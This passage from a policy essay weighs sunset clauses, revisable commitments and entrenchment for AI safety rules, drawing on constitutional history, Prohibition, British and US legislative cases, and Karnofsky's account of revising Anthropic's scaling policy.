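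Romano replies that investors always have organised allies, including labour unions, public pension funds and the lawyers who sue companies, and that businesses are often divided. She adds that if the industry does control the agencies, a public review in Congress would be harder to capture than quiet changes to the rules. She also accuses Coffee of contradicting himself, because he says agencies give way to industry yet trusts them to repair bad laws. That charge is less convincing, because an agency that gives way to industry may well remove bad rules along with good ones.

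Romano makes the stronger argument about how mistakes get corrected. Coffee's main example of a quick repair is the Sarbanes-Oxley auditing rule, but that repair took eight years.

Coffee's case against sunsets is stronger for laws that work. Coffee (2018) writes that American financial rules had moved almost entirely towards deregulation since 2012, and that the rollback had reached the stress tests for banks, which he considers perhaps the most useful part of Dodd-Frank. Because the laws were permanent, the financial industry had to win each change. If they had carried end dates, it could have won by blocking their renewal. Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, rejected sunsets for this reason, fearing that a minority in Congress could destroy a programme that the majority supported. Romano's guaranteed vote, together with a limit on debate, would overcome such obstruction, but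 it would not help if the majority had stopped caring about the law.

Expiry is a better safeguard against the abuse of government power than against an industry that wants to escape regulation, because the two cases differ in who has to seek renewal. The US Constitution forbids Congress to fund an army for more than two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton defended this limit in the *Federalist Papers*, and Gersen quotes his prediction that the opposition would rouse the public whenever the question came up. Officials who want to keep such a power must justify it again, with political rivals eager to object. When a safety law expires, the public has to ask for protection again, and the regulated companies would often prefer to be free of it.

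The benefits of AI safety laws are also hard to measure. If a law has prevented a catastrophe, reviewers five years later will find records of what companies spent on compliance but no record of the catastrophe it prevented. Romano's criteria work fairly well for banks because economists can estimate the cost of credit and the soundness of a bank. Nobody can yet estimate as confidently how much a testing rule has reduced the chance that someone uses a model to build a weapon.

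### Types of expiry and proposals for AI

Kevin Frazier, a fellow in AI law at the University of Texas, wants legislators to use sunset clauses much more often. He worries that rules written for today's technology will slow down future technology. In *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, an article in the digest of the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, he gives the example of the American rule that the driver of a stopped lorry must set out warning triangles behind it. The rule makes little sense for a driverless lorry, but regulators have not approved the obvious alternative of warning lights.

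An unconditional sunset, the simplest kind, ends a law on a set date whatever its effects have been. Frazier recommends this for emergencies such as pandemics, when a law may grant unusual powers or large sums of money. The end of the emergency removes the reason for the law, so there is less need to study how well it worked.

Other laws expire only after a required evaluation. Many American states have used this method for regulatory boards. Reviewers recommend that a board lapse, continue with changes or continue as it is, according to Baugus and Bose's *Sunset Legislation in the States* (2015). Frazier proposes something similar for AI laws, with a trial period of "several months or years" before the legislature votes on an extension. The clause would set the criteria, the share of votes needed, and whether an extension leads to another trial or makes the law permanent. Requiring two-thirds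 of the votes for renewal would reverse the effect of entrenchment by letting a minority end a law that most legislators support.

Frazier suggests that the AI centres at law schools could help write the criteria and do the evaluations. They would bring some independence, but the companies hold much of the evidence about dangerous capabilities. Romano's panel seems better suited to AI in this respect because it could demand information. Her interval of five to six years looks long for a technology that changes as fast as AI, though a shorter one would leave reviewers with less evidence.

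A law can also end when a stated event occurs. In the terrorism insurance case, the association of state insurance commissioners backed letting insurers exclude terrorism from their policies until Congress passed a law, and 45 states then allowed temporary exclusions. A state's AI law could end when a federal law on the same subject takes effect. This avoids a gap in protection, but the event may never happen, and somebody has to judge whether the federal law covers the same subject.

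Frazier also proposes sunrise clauses, under which a law takes effect only once the regulator has shown it can enforce the law. He points to California's privacy agency, which fell behind its deadlines for writing rules. A sunrise clause might have prevented that, though it would also let opponents delay a law indefinitely by denying the regulator staff and money.

He admits that sunsets often disappoint. Legislators may win over opponents by promising a serious review that never takes place, and a vague clause leaves companies unsure how much to invest in compliance. Romano thinks this uncertainty is a minor problem in finance, where most plans are short, unlike projects such as drug development, which take many years. AI companies make both short and long plans, since they can change a testing procedure in weeks but need years to build a secure data centre.

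All these arguments depend on laws being difficult for a legislature to change. A company board can rewrite its safety policy at any meeting, so it hardly needs an end date to escape an outdated rule. An end date could even weaken the policy, because the board could let an inconvenient promise lapse without voting to abandon it or explaining why.

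## The case for commitments that stay open to revision

A board or legislature can also keep a rule in force until it decides to change it, and publish its reasons when it does. People who favour this approach expect the first AI rules to contain mistakes that nobody can identify yet. They want whoever discovers one to be able to correct it without winning a supermajority or waiting for an end date. If nobody acts, the rule stays, so a useful safeguard can't lapse through neglect.

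### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, argued in 1980 that when a technology is new, people can still control it but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, argues that this knowledge comes late because early versions of a technology keep changing, and because its effects become visible only after people have deployed it widely and come to depend on it.

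The European Union had to change its AI Act while still drafting it. The Commission proposed the law in April 2021, with rules that depended on how risky each use of AI was. General-purpose models, which have no single use, then became prominent and did not fit the scheme, so negotiators added provisions for them. Reuel and Undheim (2024), in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, point out that this was possible only because the negotiations were still going on. They think the law might have been largely ineffective for these models if the models had become prominent after it passed.

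Collingridge's main advice was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo it before it does much damage. He also recommended keeping several technical options available, so that society doesn't come to rely on one, and favoring many small installations over a few very large ones. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers often reduce his advice to watching for errors.

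The case for keeping commitments open to revision applies to technologies as well as rules. A legislature may be able to tighten a lax rule within months, but by then hospitals and banks may depend on the models it allowed. An amendable rule therefore helps most when developers also release models in ways they can reverse, for instance by running them on their own servers instead of publishing the weights.

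### The value of being able to change course

Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* that being able to change course has value in itself. In their example, which Sunstein (2008) retells in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, a government must decide whether to preserve a redwood forest or let loggers clear it. If it preserves the forest and later learns that the land is worth more as timber, it can still allow logging, but if it allows logging first, it can't act on anything it later learns about the forest's value. Preservation is therefore worth more than its expected benefits, and economists call the extra amount option value. Fisher later gave three conditions for it: the costs and benefits are uncertain, the uncertainty is likely to shrink over time, and at least one of the choices is irreversible.

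Entrenching a rule limits what later decision makers can do with new knowledge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a legislature is considering a compulsory safety test for AI models that has an even chance of working. If the test works, it brings a net benefit of 10 in each of two periods. If it doesn't, it brings a loss of 6 in each period and no benefit. At the end of the first period, everyone learns whether the test works.

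| Choice | Total if the test works | Total if it doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule entrenched for both periods | 20 | −12 | 4 |
| Rule open to repeal after one period | 20 | −6 | 7 |

Being able to repeal a useless test is worth 3 on average, assuming the legislature always keeps a test that works. If it drops a working test under industry pressure with probability q, the amendable rule's average value falls to 7 − 5q. At q = 0.6, the amendable and entrenched rules are worth the same.

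Amendable rules do much less well in this comparison if the test prevents a disaster. If a working test brings a net benefit of 100 per period and everything else is unchanged, the entrenched rule averages 94 and the amendable one 97 − 50q, where q is the chance of wrongful repeal. The amendable rule's advantage disappears once q reaches 6%. The case for easy amendment is strongest where a bad rule would do about as much harm as a good one would prevent. Making rules against catastrophe easy to amend requires a lot of trust in the people who can amend them.

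Sunstein adds that a decision may be irreversible either way. Cutting fossil fuel use requires equipment whose cost nobody can recover, and may lead countries to build more nuclear plants, which have lasting risks. He still thinks the irreversible losses from climate change justify investing early in prevention, a policy of "act, then learn". An AI rule that forces a company to build an expensive secure data centre also commits money permanently. But if theft of a model's weights is the greater danger, option value favours starting with a strict rule that the legislature can later relax.

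### Karnofsky's case against rigid promises

Holden Karnofsky has made the most detailed argument for revisable commitments at an AI company. He worked with METR on the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite of its policy. According to thezvi, he was not at the company when it made the promises he later wanted to drop.

Karnofsky argues that a rigid promise is useful only if the people making it can state a rule that will still be good when it has to be applied. Otherwise the promise makes the right decision harder. It may divert safety staff from more important work, or lead employees to satisfy its wording and forget its purpose. If the rule is burdensome and achieves little, it may also turn people against safety measures in general.

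A rule for when an AI company should pause is difficult to write. Karnofsky can imagine circumstances where Anthropic ought to pause even if nobody else does, and he has described some of them in a private document. But those circumstances depend on the political climate and on what evidence would convince other people, and he has very little confidence that he could turn them into a precise rule.

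Anthropic's experience with capability thresholds gave him further reason for doubt. The company adopted stricter safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer argue convincingly that its models posed little risk of helping people make chemical or biological weapons. More than nine months later, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Its announcement of the new policy describes this as a "zone of ambiguity" (Anthropic, 2026). The models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but these couldn't show how much the models would help someone in practice. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help it persuade governments and competitors to act, and the uncertain results made this much harder.

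He also argues that targets nobody can reach distort risk assessment. People generally understood the old policy to require Anthropic to protect the weights of its next generations of models from state-backed attackers. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. But Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND which found that security against the most capable attackers is "currently not possible". If the company had concluded that a model had crossed the threshold, its policy would have required it to pause or slow down, possibly for years.

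Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the dangerous capability or that the safeguards would soon be good enough. He doesn't believe the company made unreasonable judgements as a result, but he didn't want its staff to keep working under that pressure. GovAI also reports that the company gave this pressure as one of its reasons for the change.

A penalty large enough to stop a company from releasing a model that fails a test also gives it a strong reason to avoid finding that the model has failed, which is a real difficulty for defenders of binding commitments. One remedy is to weaken the consequences, as Anthropic did. Another is to let an outsider decide whether the model has failed. Karnofsky supports outside review but considers it experimental. Reviewers would see highly sensitive information, the company could do little about an unfair verdict, and many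 suitable experts have social or financial ties to Anthropic's staff. These are good reasons to introduce outside review gradually, but they don't show that Anthropic had to drop its promise in the meantime.

Karnofsky concludes that the best targets are ambitious but achievable, and likely to help even if circumstances change. His favourite example is Anthropic's work to prevent jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse. Researchers had to develop filters, engineers had to run them in live products, and other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked. He believes the company would not have protected its models as well without a public commitment that all these departments knew about.

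Security was a less clear success. The old policy led the company to concentrate on protecting model weights, particularly by limiting how fast data could leave its systems, and Karnofsky worries that the company neglected more ordinary precautions. He compares choosing a target to running a five-kilometre race, where he would run faster trying to beat his own record than the world record. The new policy therefore has Anthropic publish safety goals, grade its own progress and report regularly on the risks of its models.

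### Duties in statute, details in regulation

Legislatures can get some of the same flexibility by fixing a duty in a statute and letting a regulator settle the details. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) recommended this when the British government was drafting an AI bill. Under its proposal, Parliament would require developers of the most capable models to manage and report risks. Government departments, regulators and expert bodies would decide which models to cover, how to test them and what the reports should contain.

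The thresholds that determine which AI models a rule covers show why it might help to keep commitments open to revision. The EU AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training, a US executive order of 2023 used 10²⁶, and a Californian bill used a training cost of $100 million. All three are imperfect measures of danger, because training costs may fall and somebody could build a small model specifically for a harmful purpose. The institute expected that regulators would need to combine several measures and update them, which would be slow if each update required an act of Parliament.

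Delegation works only if the regulator is competent, and the institute warned that many British regulators lacked money and technical expertise. The government had given them £10 million to develop their AI capabilities. A regulator can also strip a duty of any effect, without any change to the statute, by setting the threshold high enough to exempt every existing model. Delegation therefore protects a commitment only if the legislature limits how far the regulator may loosen the threshold, or at least requires it to justify doing so in public.

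Rules that are easy to improve are usually easy to abolish too. The 2023 executive order on AI left much to the discretion of government agencies, and any president could modify it. President Trump revoked it in January 2025 (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025, *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*).

### Research on adaptive governance

Reuel and Undheim want to build revision into AI law from the beginning. They borrow the idea of adaptive governance from environmental policy, where managers adjust their rules as they see how an ecosystem responds. They propose that committees inside government, made up of permanent officials and invited outside experts, review technical progress and recommend changes. The original law could let the government adopt these recommendations through a shorter procedure, or schedule rounds of revision in advance. They suggest trying this with a few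 rules first.

They admit that speed can weaken oversight and make analysis shallow, and that frequent changes leave companies unsure what the law will require. To reduce these problems, they propose periods of deeper study and public consultation, timetables set in advance, and transitions during which both the old and new rules are valid.

Industry might also gain too much influence over the revisions. Reuel and Undheim observe that most expertise on advanced AI is inside the companies, so the committees would depend on people with a stake in the result. Coffee's worry that industry stays engaged after public attention fades may apply even more strongly to these revisions than to sunsets, since small technical changes attract less notice than a renewal vote.

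Kolt and colleagues also favour rules that respond to new information, but they warn against putting off all action until that information arrives. They compare AI to a pandemic, in which closing borders does the most good before anyone knows how serious the disease is. When harm spreads between connected systems, delay can multiply it, while the burden of an early precaution often grows only steadily. A regulator might therefore tighten a standard after interim tests suggest a dangerous capability, without waiting for a full study.

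Existing AI frameworks generally don't specify what evidence should lead to a change. Kolt and colleagues see advantages in this, because nobody can list every relevant development in advance. But it also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a regulator changed a rule because of new evidence or because of lobbying.

### The risk of locking in a mistake

People who entrench a mistaken rule may be unable to correct it for a long time after they recognise the mistake. The US Constitution's protection of the slave trade until 1808 shows that people can also entrench a moral wrong. The makers of an AI rule might misjudge whose interests matter or which freedoms to give up for safety. Such errors are harder to detect than a faulty test because no experiment can settle moral questions. People have often recognised moral mistakes only after long argument, so correcting them requires that dissenters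 be free to object and that somebody have the power to act on their objections.

AI could make some mistakes more persistent. Kolt and colleagues describe how one model's output can enter the training data of later models, so that errors and biases build up. Developers also use AI models to evaluate the safety of other models. If a law required models to follow a mistaken standard of acceptable behaviour, developers would train their models to meet it, and those models might pass it on through training data and evaluations. Repealing the law would then not be enough to remove the mistake. This possibility is speculative, but it is a reason to demand more confidence before entrenching values than before entrenching, say, a duty to report accidents.

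Flexible rules can also lead to lock-in. A government that can easily revise the rules on AI could remove limits on surveillance and then use AI to suppress its critics. A later majority might then never be able to reverse the change. Someone who worries mainly about permanent mistakes therefore has reason to keep most rules amendable but to entrench free elections, independent courts and the right to propose amendments.

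### Freedom to do nothing

Karnofsky acknowledges that the flexibility that lets a company do the right thing also lets it do nothing. A company could adopt a policy like Anthropic's new one, publish a vague plan and a superficial risk report, and still fully comply with the policy.

Karnofsky replies that no policy text could make a company careful if nobody there cared about safety, because experts don't yet understand the risks well enough to write sufficiently detailed rules. He also believes no leading AI company would pause for long on its own because of such a policy, so he sees little loss in admitting this. He expects publicity to do more. Outsiders can compare what companies publish, and if one company's reports are good, others will be under pressure to match them. Within a company, a missed goal can embarrass its leaders and count against staff in performance reviews. Karnofsky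 has seen colleagues hesitate to weaken a safeguard because they would have to explain it in the next public report.

The point about pausing fits awkwardly with his complaint about the old policy. If the company was never going to pause, it is less clear why the prospect of a pause put so much pressure on its risk assessments. Perhaps staff wanted to avoid the embarrassment of breaking the promise. But in that case the promise had some force, which the company gave up by removing the promise.

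Karnofsky's best evidence is ambiguous. Anthropic improved its defences against jailbreaks under the old policy, when failure could in principle have delayed a model. Karnofsky thinks the shared public goal mattered more than that threat, and he may be right, but the episode can't show that such a goal works equally well without the threat. He says he can't be confident the new approach will succeed.

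Publicity restrains a company only if readers can tell a good report from a bad one and the company cares what they think. Anthropic writes its own risk reports and redacts parts of the public versions, and its February policy required outside review only in certain circumstances. Karnofsky concedes that the pressure on other companies will depend on how much people worry about AI risks. If public concern fades, a company that is free to revise its commitments will have less reason to revise them well.

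Karnofsky wants it to be "hard to change good policies for bad reasons", and easier to change bad ones. He points out that revising Anthropic's policy took about a year of effort, so the company could not in practice rewrite it whenever it liked. But that difficulty came from inside the company, and people who stood to gain from a looser policy could decide how much of the difficulty to keep. He hopes that outsiders will judge each change on its merits, which they can do only if they have the evidence. Their criticism may come in time if the change is to a technical standard that the company can restore the next month, but it will probably come too late if the company loosens a safeguard and then releases a dangerous model.

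## Do entrenched rules hold when a later majority wants to change them?

If criticism of a weakened safeguard may come too late, the alternative is to make the safeguard hard to weaken, which helps only if the protection holds when a later majority wants to remove it. Constitutions provide the longest record of such protections, because nearly every country has one and most are harder to change than ordinary laws. Legislatures have also tried to protect ordinary statutes from their successors, with much less success.

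### How long constitutions last

Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) traced the constitutions of independent states from 1789 to 2006 in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*. They counted 792, of which 192 were still in force. They classed a change as an amendment if politicians followed the constitution's own amending procedure, and as a replacement if politicians ignored it. The average constitution lasted 17 years, close to the 19 that Jefferson proposed. Only 19% were expected to last 50 years.

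The researchers then estimated what raised or lowered a constitution's risk of ending in any given year. A coup more than doubled the risk, while giving courts the power to review laws cut it by about 43%. Constitutions that were easier to amend also tended to last much longer. The researchers measured ease of amendment by estimating how much each procedural hurdle reduced the chance of an amendment, after allowing for other causes of reform. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70% chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 13% for one that was one standard deviation harder to amend.

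Elkins and colleagues had expected this, because a president who wants to exceed the constitution's limits can either amend it or discard it, and has less reason to discard it if amendment is easy. Brazil's constitution barred President Getúlio Vargas from re-election, and in 1937 he declared it void and replaced it. Later presidents of Brazil, Argentina and Colombia instead obtained further terms by amendment, and their constitutions survived without the original term limits.

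Norway's constitution of 1814 has also lasted through frequent amendment. Its legislature had amended it 316 times, in 67 years, when the news site The Local reported on the research. A legislature that wants an AI safety agency to last could therefore make the agency's detailed rules fairly easy to amend, so that a government that objects to one rule can change it without abolishing the agency. This does little to protect a particular safeguard, such as a ban on releasing models that fail a test, because the agency might survive by giving up that safeguard.

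Inclusion and detail had smaller effects. Constitutions lasted longer if voters or an elected convention had ratified them, but only in democracies, not in dictatorships. Long constitutions lasted slightly longer than short ones, which surprised the researchers. The US Constitution is an exception, because it has lasted despite being short, very hard to amend and written by a small group.

The political scientist Tsebelis (2021), in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*, questions some of this evidence because the three researchers' 2009 book measured flexibility partly by how often countries amended their constitutions, and included dictatorships, where the text may not restrain anyone. Still, among the democratic constitutions more than a century old in his own data, he counts six that are easy to amend and three that are hard. Easy amendment may also not be what makes constitutions last, since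 politicians who trust one another may agree to an easy amendment rule and also have little reason to discard the constitution.

### Amendment rules and amendment culture

Ginsburg and Melton, two of the three researchers, later questioned whether the formal rule affects even how often countries amend their constitutions. Their 2015 paper, *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?*, argued that "amendment culture", meaning shared attitudes about whether amendment is desirable, predicts change better than the rule does. In Britain, for example, Parliament can change any constitutional rule by an ordinary vote, but political restraint keeps many of the rules stable. Ginsburg and Melton analysed 790 constitutions and, according to Tsebelis, found no statistically significant effect for any feature of the amendment procedure.

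Nobody had surveyed these attitudes across so many countries, so Ginsburg and Melton used the rate at which each country had amended its previous constitution as a proxy. Countries on their first constitution scored zero. Contiades and Fotiadou (*The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability*, 2016) complain that this reduces culture to a single number and omits most of what makes it important.

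The American case shows how the measure can mislead. The previous US constitution, the Articles of Confederation, was never amended, so on this measure the American culture of amendment looks "fossilized", as *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* puts it. But amending the Articles required the consent of every state, and in 1782 Rhode Island's refusal alone blocked a proposed import duty. The score of zero may reflect the unanimity rule more than reluctance to change.

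Tsebelis built his own index of how hard constitutions are to amend, covering 94 democracies, and asked experts to rate the importance of each amendment. He found that strict rules make important amendments rare, while lenient rules allow them if politicians want them. The pattern became clearer as he narrowed the analysis to more important amendments. A chapter of his 2025 book, *Constitutional Rigidity and Amendment Rate*, extends the analysis to 103 democracies. It also reports that his index and Ginsburg and Melton's have a correlation of only 0.09 across 66 countries, which shows how little scholars agree on which constitutions are rigid.

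Other research is divided too. *Social Capital, Institutional Rules, and Constitutional Amendment Rates* lists six studies suggesting that rigid rules reduce amendments and four that found no effect. Tsebelis's result seems the most relevant to AI, because removing a major safety rule would be an important change and the question arises mainly in democracies. That result suggests that a safeguard in a rigid constitution would usually withstand an ordinary majority. But amendment counts leave out the most direct evidence, which would be amendments that a majority wanted but failed to pass.

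A rule can also change while its text stays the same. Levinson and Sachs observe that the most important changes to the US Constitution have come from new interpretations by courts, politicians and the public. Entrenching an AI statute would not stop a regulator from making it ineffective by raising the threshold at which it applies.

### Eternity clauses and the courts

In 1669 the philosopher John Locke helped write a constitution for the colony of Carolina that was supposed to be unamendable. Richard Albert, a constitutional scholar interviewed by Leviton in *Made to Be Broken*, cites it as an early attempt at perfection that did not last. Modern eternity clauses usually protect a few principles and leave the rest of the constitution open to amendment.

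The best-known entrenchment clause is Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law. Most amendments to the Basic Law need two-thirds of the votes in both chambers of the legislature, but Article 79(3) forbids any amendment that affects the division of the country into states, the states' participation in lawmaking, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20. Article 1 protects human dignity, and Article 20 makes Germany a democratic and social federal state bound by law. The drafters, writing in 1949, remembered that Hitler had used a two-thirds vote in March 1933 to let his government legislate without parliament.

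Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law does not include itself in what it protects from amendment, but most German lawyers think the legislature could not evade it by repealing it first. Its protection could still end under Article 146, because the Basic Law ceases to apply when the German people freely adopt a new constitution.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has never struck down an amendment under Article 79(3), so the clause has mainly affected how judges read other laws. In 1970 the court upheld an amendment that allowed secret surveillance of letters and telephone calls without recourse to the courts, although three judges dissented. In 2004 it upheld an amendment that allowed the bugging of homes, but struck down much of the statute implementing it. In 2009 it ruled that, under the clause, Germany could not join a European federal state without a new constitution.

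India's constitution has no clause that makes any provision unamendable, but in 1973 the country's Supreme Court ruled, by seven votes to six, that Parliament could not alter the constitution's "basic structure". In 2015 the court used this doctrine to strike down an amendment on the appointment of judges that Parliament had passed almost without opposition.

A court can also remove an eternity clause. The constitution of Honduras barred presidents from seeking re-election and forbade amending that bar. In 2015 the Supreme Court declared the bar inapplicable, and the sitting president ran again and won in 2017. *Changing the Rules* (Tsebelis, 2025) disputes the idea that judicial interpretation generally supersedes the amendment rules in democracies, but judges are often the only people who can decide what an eternity clause still forbids.

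An eternity clause on AI would give future judges the same power. If it protected "human control" of AI systems, judges would have to decide what counts as control in systems its drafters had never seen. They might apply it more sensibly than a fixed technical rule would allow, or read it so narrowly that it protected very little.

### Fourteen years of Prohibition

The Eighteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, which banned the manufacture, sale and transport of alcoholic drinks, took effect in January 1920. Of the 48 states, only Connecticut and Rhode Island never ratified it. Repeal needed two-thirds of both houses of Congress and 36 states, so any 13 states could have blocked it. Morris Sheppard, a senator who had sponsored the ban, said in 1930 that repeal had as much chance as a hummingbird had of flying to Mars with the Washington Monument tied to its tail. Congress proposed repeal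 in February 1933, and enough states had ratified it by that December.

Prohibition had been losing force for years. New York repealed its own enforcement law in 1923 and left enforcement to an overstretched federal government. In March 1933, before the states had voted on repeal, Congress legalised weak beer by declaring that it was not intoxicating. By then the Depression had also made tax revenue from alcohol much more attractive.

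The American Prospect's *Constitutional Amendmentitis* (1995) points out that only two amendments have tried outright to govern social policy, Prohibition and the amendment that repealed it. Most of the others concern rights or how government is structured. A constitutional ban on training AI models above a certain size would resemble Prohibition, because its success would depend on later governments funding inspectors and refusing to redefine the size limit. Because the ban would be hard to repeal, its text might stay in the constitution for a decade or more after inspections had stopped.

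### Whether a legislature may entrench a statute

Few AI safety rules are likely to get into a constitution, so the status of ordinary statutes matters more. Posner and Vermeule defend entrenchment by comparing it with other ways legislators shape the future, such as creating an agency or attaching a sunset clause. They argue that entrenchment can even leave successors freer. For example, a government that wants to convince a hostile country that it will stay well armed can pass a military budget that only a two-thirds vote can cut, or station troops abroad where withdrawing them would be politically painful. If the law forbids entrenchment, the government will station the troops, even though a later majority might dislike the budget less.

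Posner and Vermeule also answer the objection that a later legislature could get around an entrenched rule. For example, it could leave a ban on bicycles in the park untouched but rename the park a "recreational area", or order the police to concentrate on litter. They reply that courts deal with such evasions all the time, as in tax law. They take no position on whether courts should enforce entrenched statutes, but they think a later legislature that ignored one would be acting illegally even if no judge could stop it.

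In a 2003 reply, law professors John C. Roberts and Erwin Chemerinsky argued, as Levinson and Sachs report, that later legislatures know more than earlier ones and that entrenchment would magnify the harm done by an extreme or badly motivated majority. In their example, a narrow majority abolishes the death penalty, expects angry voters to elect supporters of the death penalty, and entrenches abolition to thwart them. A party about to lose power would be obviously tempted to do this. Stewart Sterk, another law professor, also defended the traditional rule in a reply that year.

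Another objection, made by John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport and quoted in Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part II)* (2013), is that a statute binding later legislatures would work exactly like an amendment to the US Constitution. The Constitution allows amendments only through the procedure in Article V, so a legislature cannot create one by passing a law. Posner and Vermeule partly concede that an entrenching statute works like an amendment when they call it a "mini-constitution".

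Posner and Vermeule's critics have the stronger argument about legitimacy, because a bare majority should not be able to impose a two-thirds requirement that it never had to meet. But Posner and Vermeule are right that a ban on open entrenchment pushes legislators towards other methods. In any case, drafters of an American AI statute should assume courts would not hold a later Congress to a supermajority clause.

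### The British two-thirds rule

Until 2011, a British prime minister could in practice choose the date of a general election by asking the monarch to dissolve Parliament. The Fixed-term Parliaments Act took this power away. The Conservatives and the smaller Liberal Democrats had just formed a coalition, and neither wanted the other to be able to force an election when it suited them. The Act set elections five years apart and allowed an early one only if two-thirds of all members of the House of Commons (434 of 650) voted for it, or if the government lost a vote of confidence and the House did not support any government within 14 days.

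The two-thirds rule did not stop Theresa May from getting an early election in 2017, when 522 members voted for one. In 2019 Boris Johnson, who had no majority, asked for an early election three times during the dispute over leaving the European Union. Most of the opposition abstained, and he got 298, 293 and 299 votes, all short of two-thirds.

The day after the third defeat, the government introduced a short bill to hold an election on 12 December, whatever the 2011 Act required. A bill needs only a simple majority. By then the Scottish National Party and the Liberal Democrats were willing to support an election if the law fixed its date, and Labour soon agreed too. The bill passed the Commons in a single day by 438 votes to 20 and became law two days later. In 2022 Parliament repealed the 2011 Act.

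The final vote exceeded 434, so the government had enough support to satisfy the rule it was bypassing. But the bill's supporters did not need to know beforehand whether they could reach two-thirds. The rule had delayed Johnson for eight weeks, though the opposition could also have voted down or amended a bill during that time. Once most members wanted an election, the rule no longer prevented one.

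An AI law could fail in the same way. Suppose it let a safety regulator lift a limit on model training only if two-thirds of its board agreed. The regulator would have to obey, but the legislature could lift the limit itself with a one-page bill. Such a clause is still useful against a minister or regulator acting alone, because the government would have to change the law in public.

### The board that Congress tried to protect

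The US Congress created the Independent Payment Advisory Board in 2010 as part of the Affordable Care Act. Medicare, the federal health insurance scheme for older people, was growing more expensive, and members of Congress found it hard to resist doctors, hospitals and patients who opposed cuts. If spending was on course to exceed a target, the board's 15 members would propose savings, which would take effect automatically unless Congress passed an alternative that saved as much. The arrangement resembles the base-closing commissions that Posner and Vermeule describe, in which legislators hand a painful decision to somebody else because they expect to give way to local pressure.

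Congress also restricted its own power to abolish the board. The Act provided for a special resolution with prescribed wording. A member had to introduce it between 1 January and 1 February 2017, and three-fifths of all members of both houses had to pass it by 15 August. Read literally, the Act provided no other way to end the board's process at any time.

Members introduced resolutions in time, but Congress let the August deadline pass. It then abolished the board in February 2018 with a few lines in a large budget law, which passed the Senate by 71 votes to 28 and the House by 240 to 186. The repeal took effect even though it missed the deadline and fell short of the required three-fifths majority in the House, which would have been 261 votes.

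The board had never met. No president had nominated any members, and Medicare spending had not grown fast enough to trigger the process. It therefore had no staff whose jobs depended on it and no achievements. Its opponents included the medical industry and many Democrats, while the taxpayers who might have gained from lower spending had little reason to notice.

An AI agency with the power to block a model's release could have just as few defenders. A clause that made the agency hard to abolish would do little to protect it if nobody depended on its work. Its founders would do better to appoint its members quickly and give it regular duties from the start, such as testing models for hospitals and government departments.

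### Protection without a special clause

Social Security, the standard case of functional entrenchment, has survived since 1935. In 2007 the legal scholar Ernest Young predicted that its promise of support in old age was less likely to disappear within ten years than the constitutional rights to burn a flag or have an abortion. The Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, and Social Security still pays pensions. Levinson and Sachs describe three ways to make a policy last this way.

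One way to entrench a policy is to strengthen its supporters or weaken its opponents. For example, a coalition that favours strict climate rules but expects to lose power could create tradeable pollution permits, so that the companies that own and trade them will defend the system. A legislature could do something similar for AI by requiring independent safety tests, which would create an industry of testing firms with a reason to lobby against repeal. Insurers might also oppose repeal if they used the tests to set their prices.

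A majority can also use the same method to weaken its opponents. In 2011 Wisconsin's Republican legislature sharply restricted public-sector unions, which usually support Democrats, but exempted those that had endorsed the Republican governor.

Politicians can also change who belongs to the political community. The climate coalition might drive polluting industries abroad, where they would have less influence on American politics. This would work badly for AI, because even if a developer lost some political influence by moving overseas, people could still use its models over the internet, and a dangerous model could do as much harm as before.

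The remaining method is to give the decision to a body that is more sympathetic or better insulated from political change. The climate coalition could delegate broad powers to the Environmental Protection Agency. An AI safety agency might provide similar protection if it had expert staff and independent funding, although a hostile president could still appoint a new head.

Physical changes and contracts can have the same effect. Posner and Vermeule's legislature could replace the park's concrete paths with gravel, making it expensive to bring the cyclists back. A government could sign long contracts with safety laboratories, so that a successor would have to pay compensation to end the programme. Secure data centres may have a similar effect in AI, because a company that has already built one saves less by abandoning the security rule than it would have saved by never having to comply.

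Levinson and Sachs ask why lawyers condemn formal entrenchment but mostly ignore functional entrenchment, which can frustrate a later majority just as effectively. They consider several justifications for this difference and find none fully persuasive. Functional entrenchment leaves the legal power to repeal intact, so a determined enough majority can act without breaking any rule. But it is harder to see than a clause requiring a two-thirds vote, and nobody has to vote for it openly.

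Entrenchment also protects mistakes. If a compulsory AI test turned out to be useless, the firms that sold it would still want companies to buy it. The largest developers might support them, because they can afford a pointless test more easily than smaller competitors can. A legislature could reduce this danger by funding safety testing in general without guaranteeing a market for any particular test. Testing firms would then have a reason to defend the law but could still lose business to a better method.

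## What happens when laws reach their expiry date?

An end date could prevent people who profit from a mistaken rule from protecting it indefinitely, but only if legislators reconsider the rule when the date arrives. They may instead renew it without much thought, or let a good law lapse because they are deadlocked or busy with something else. American legislatures have done all of these since the 1970s.

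### The states' experiment

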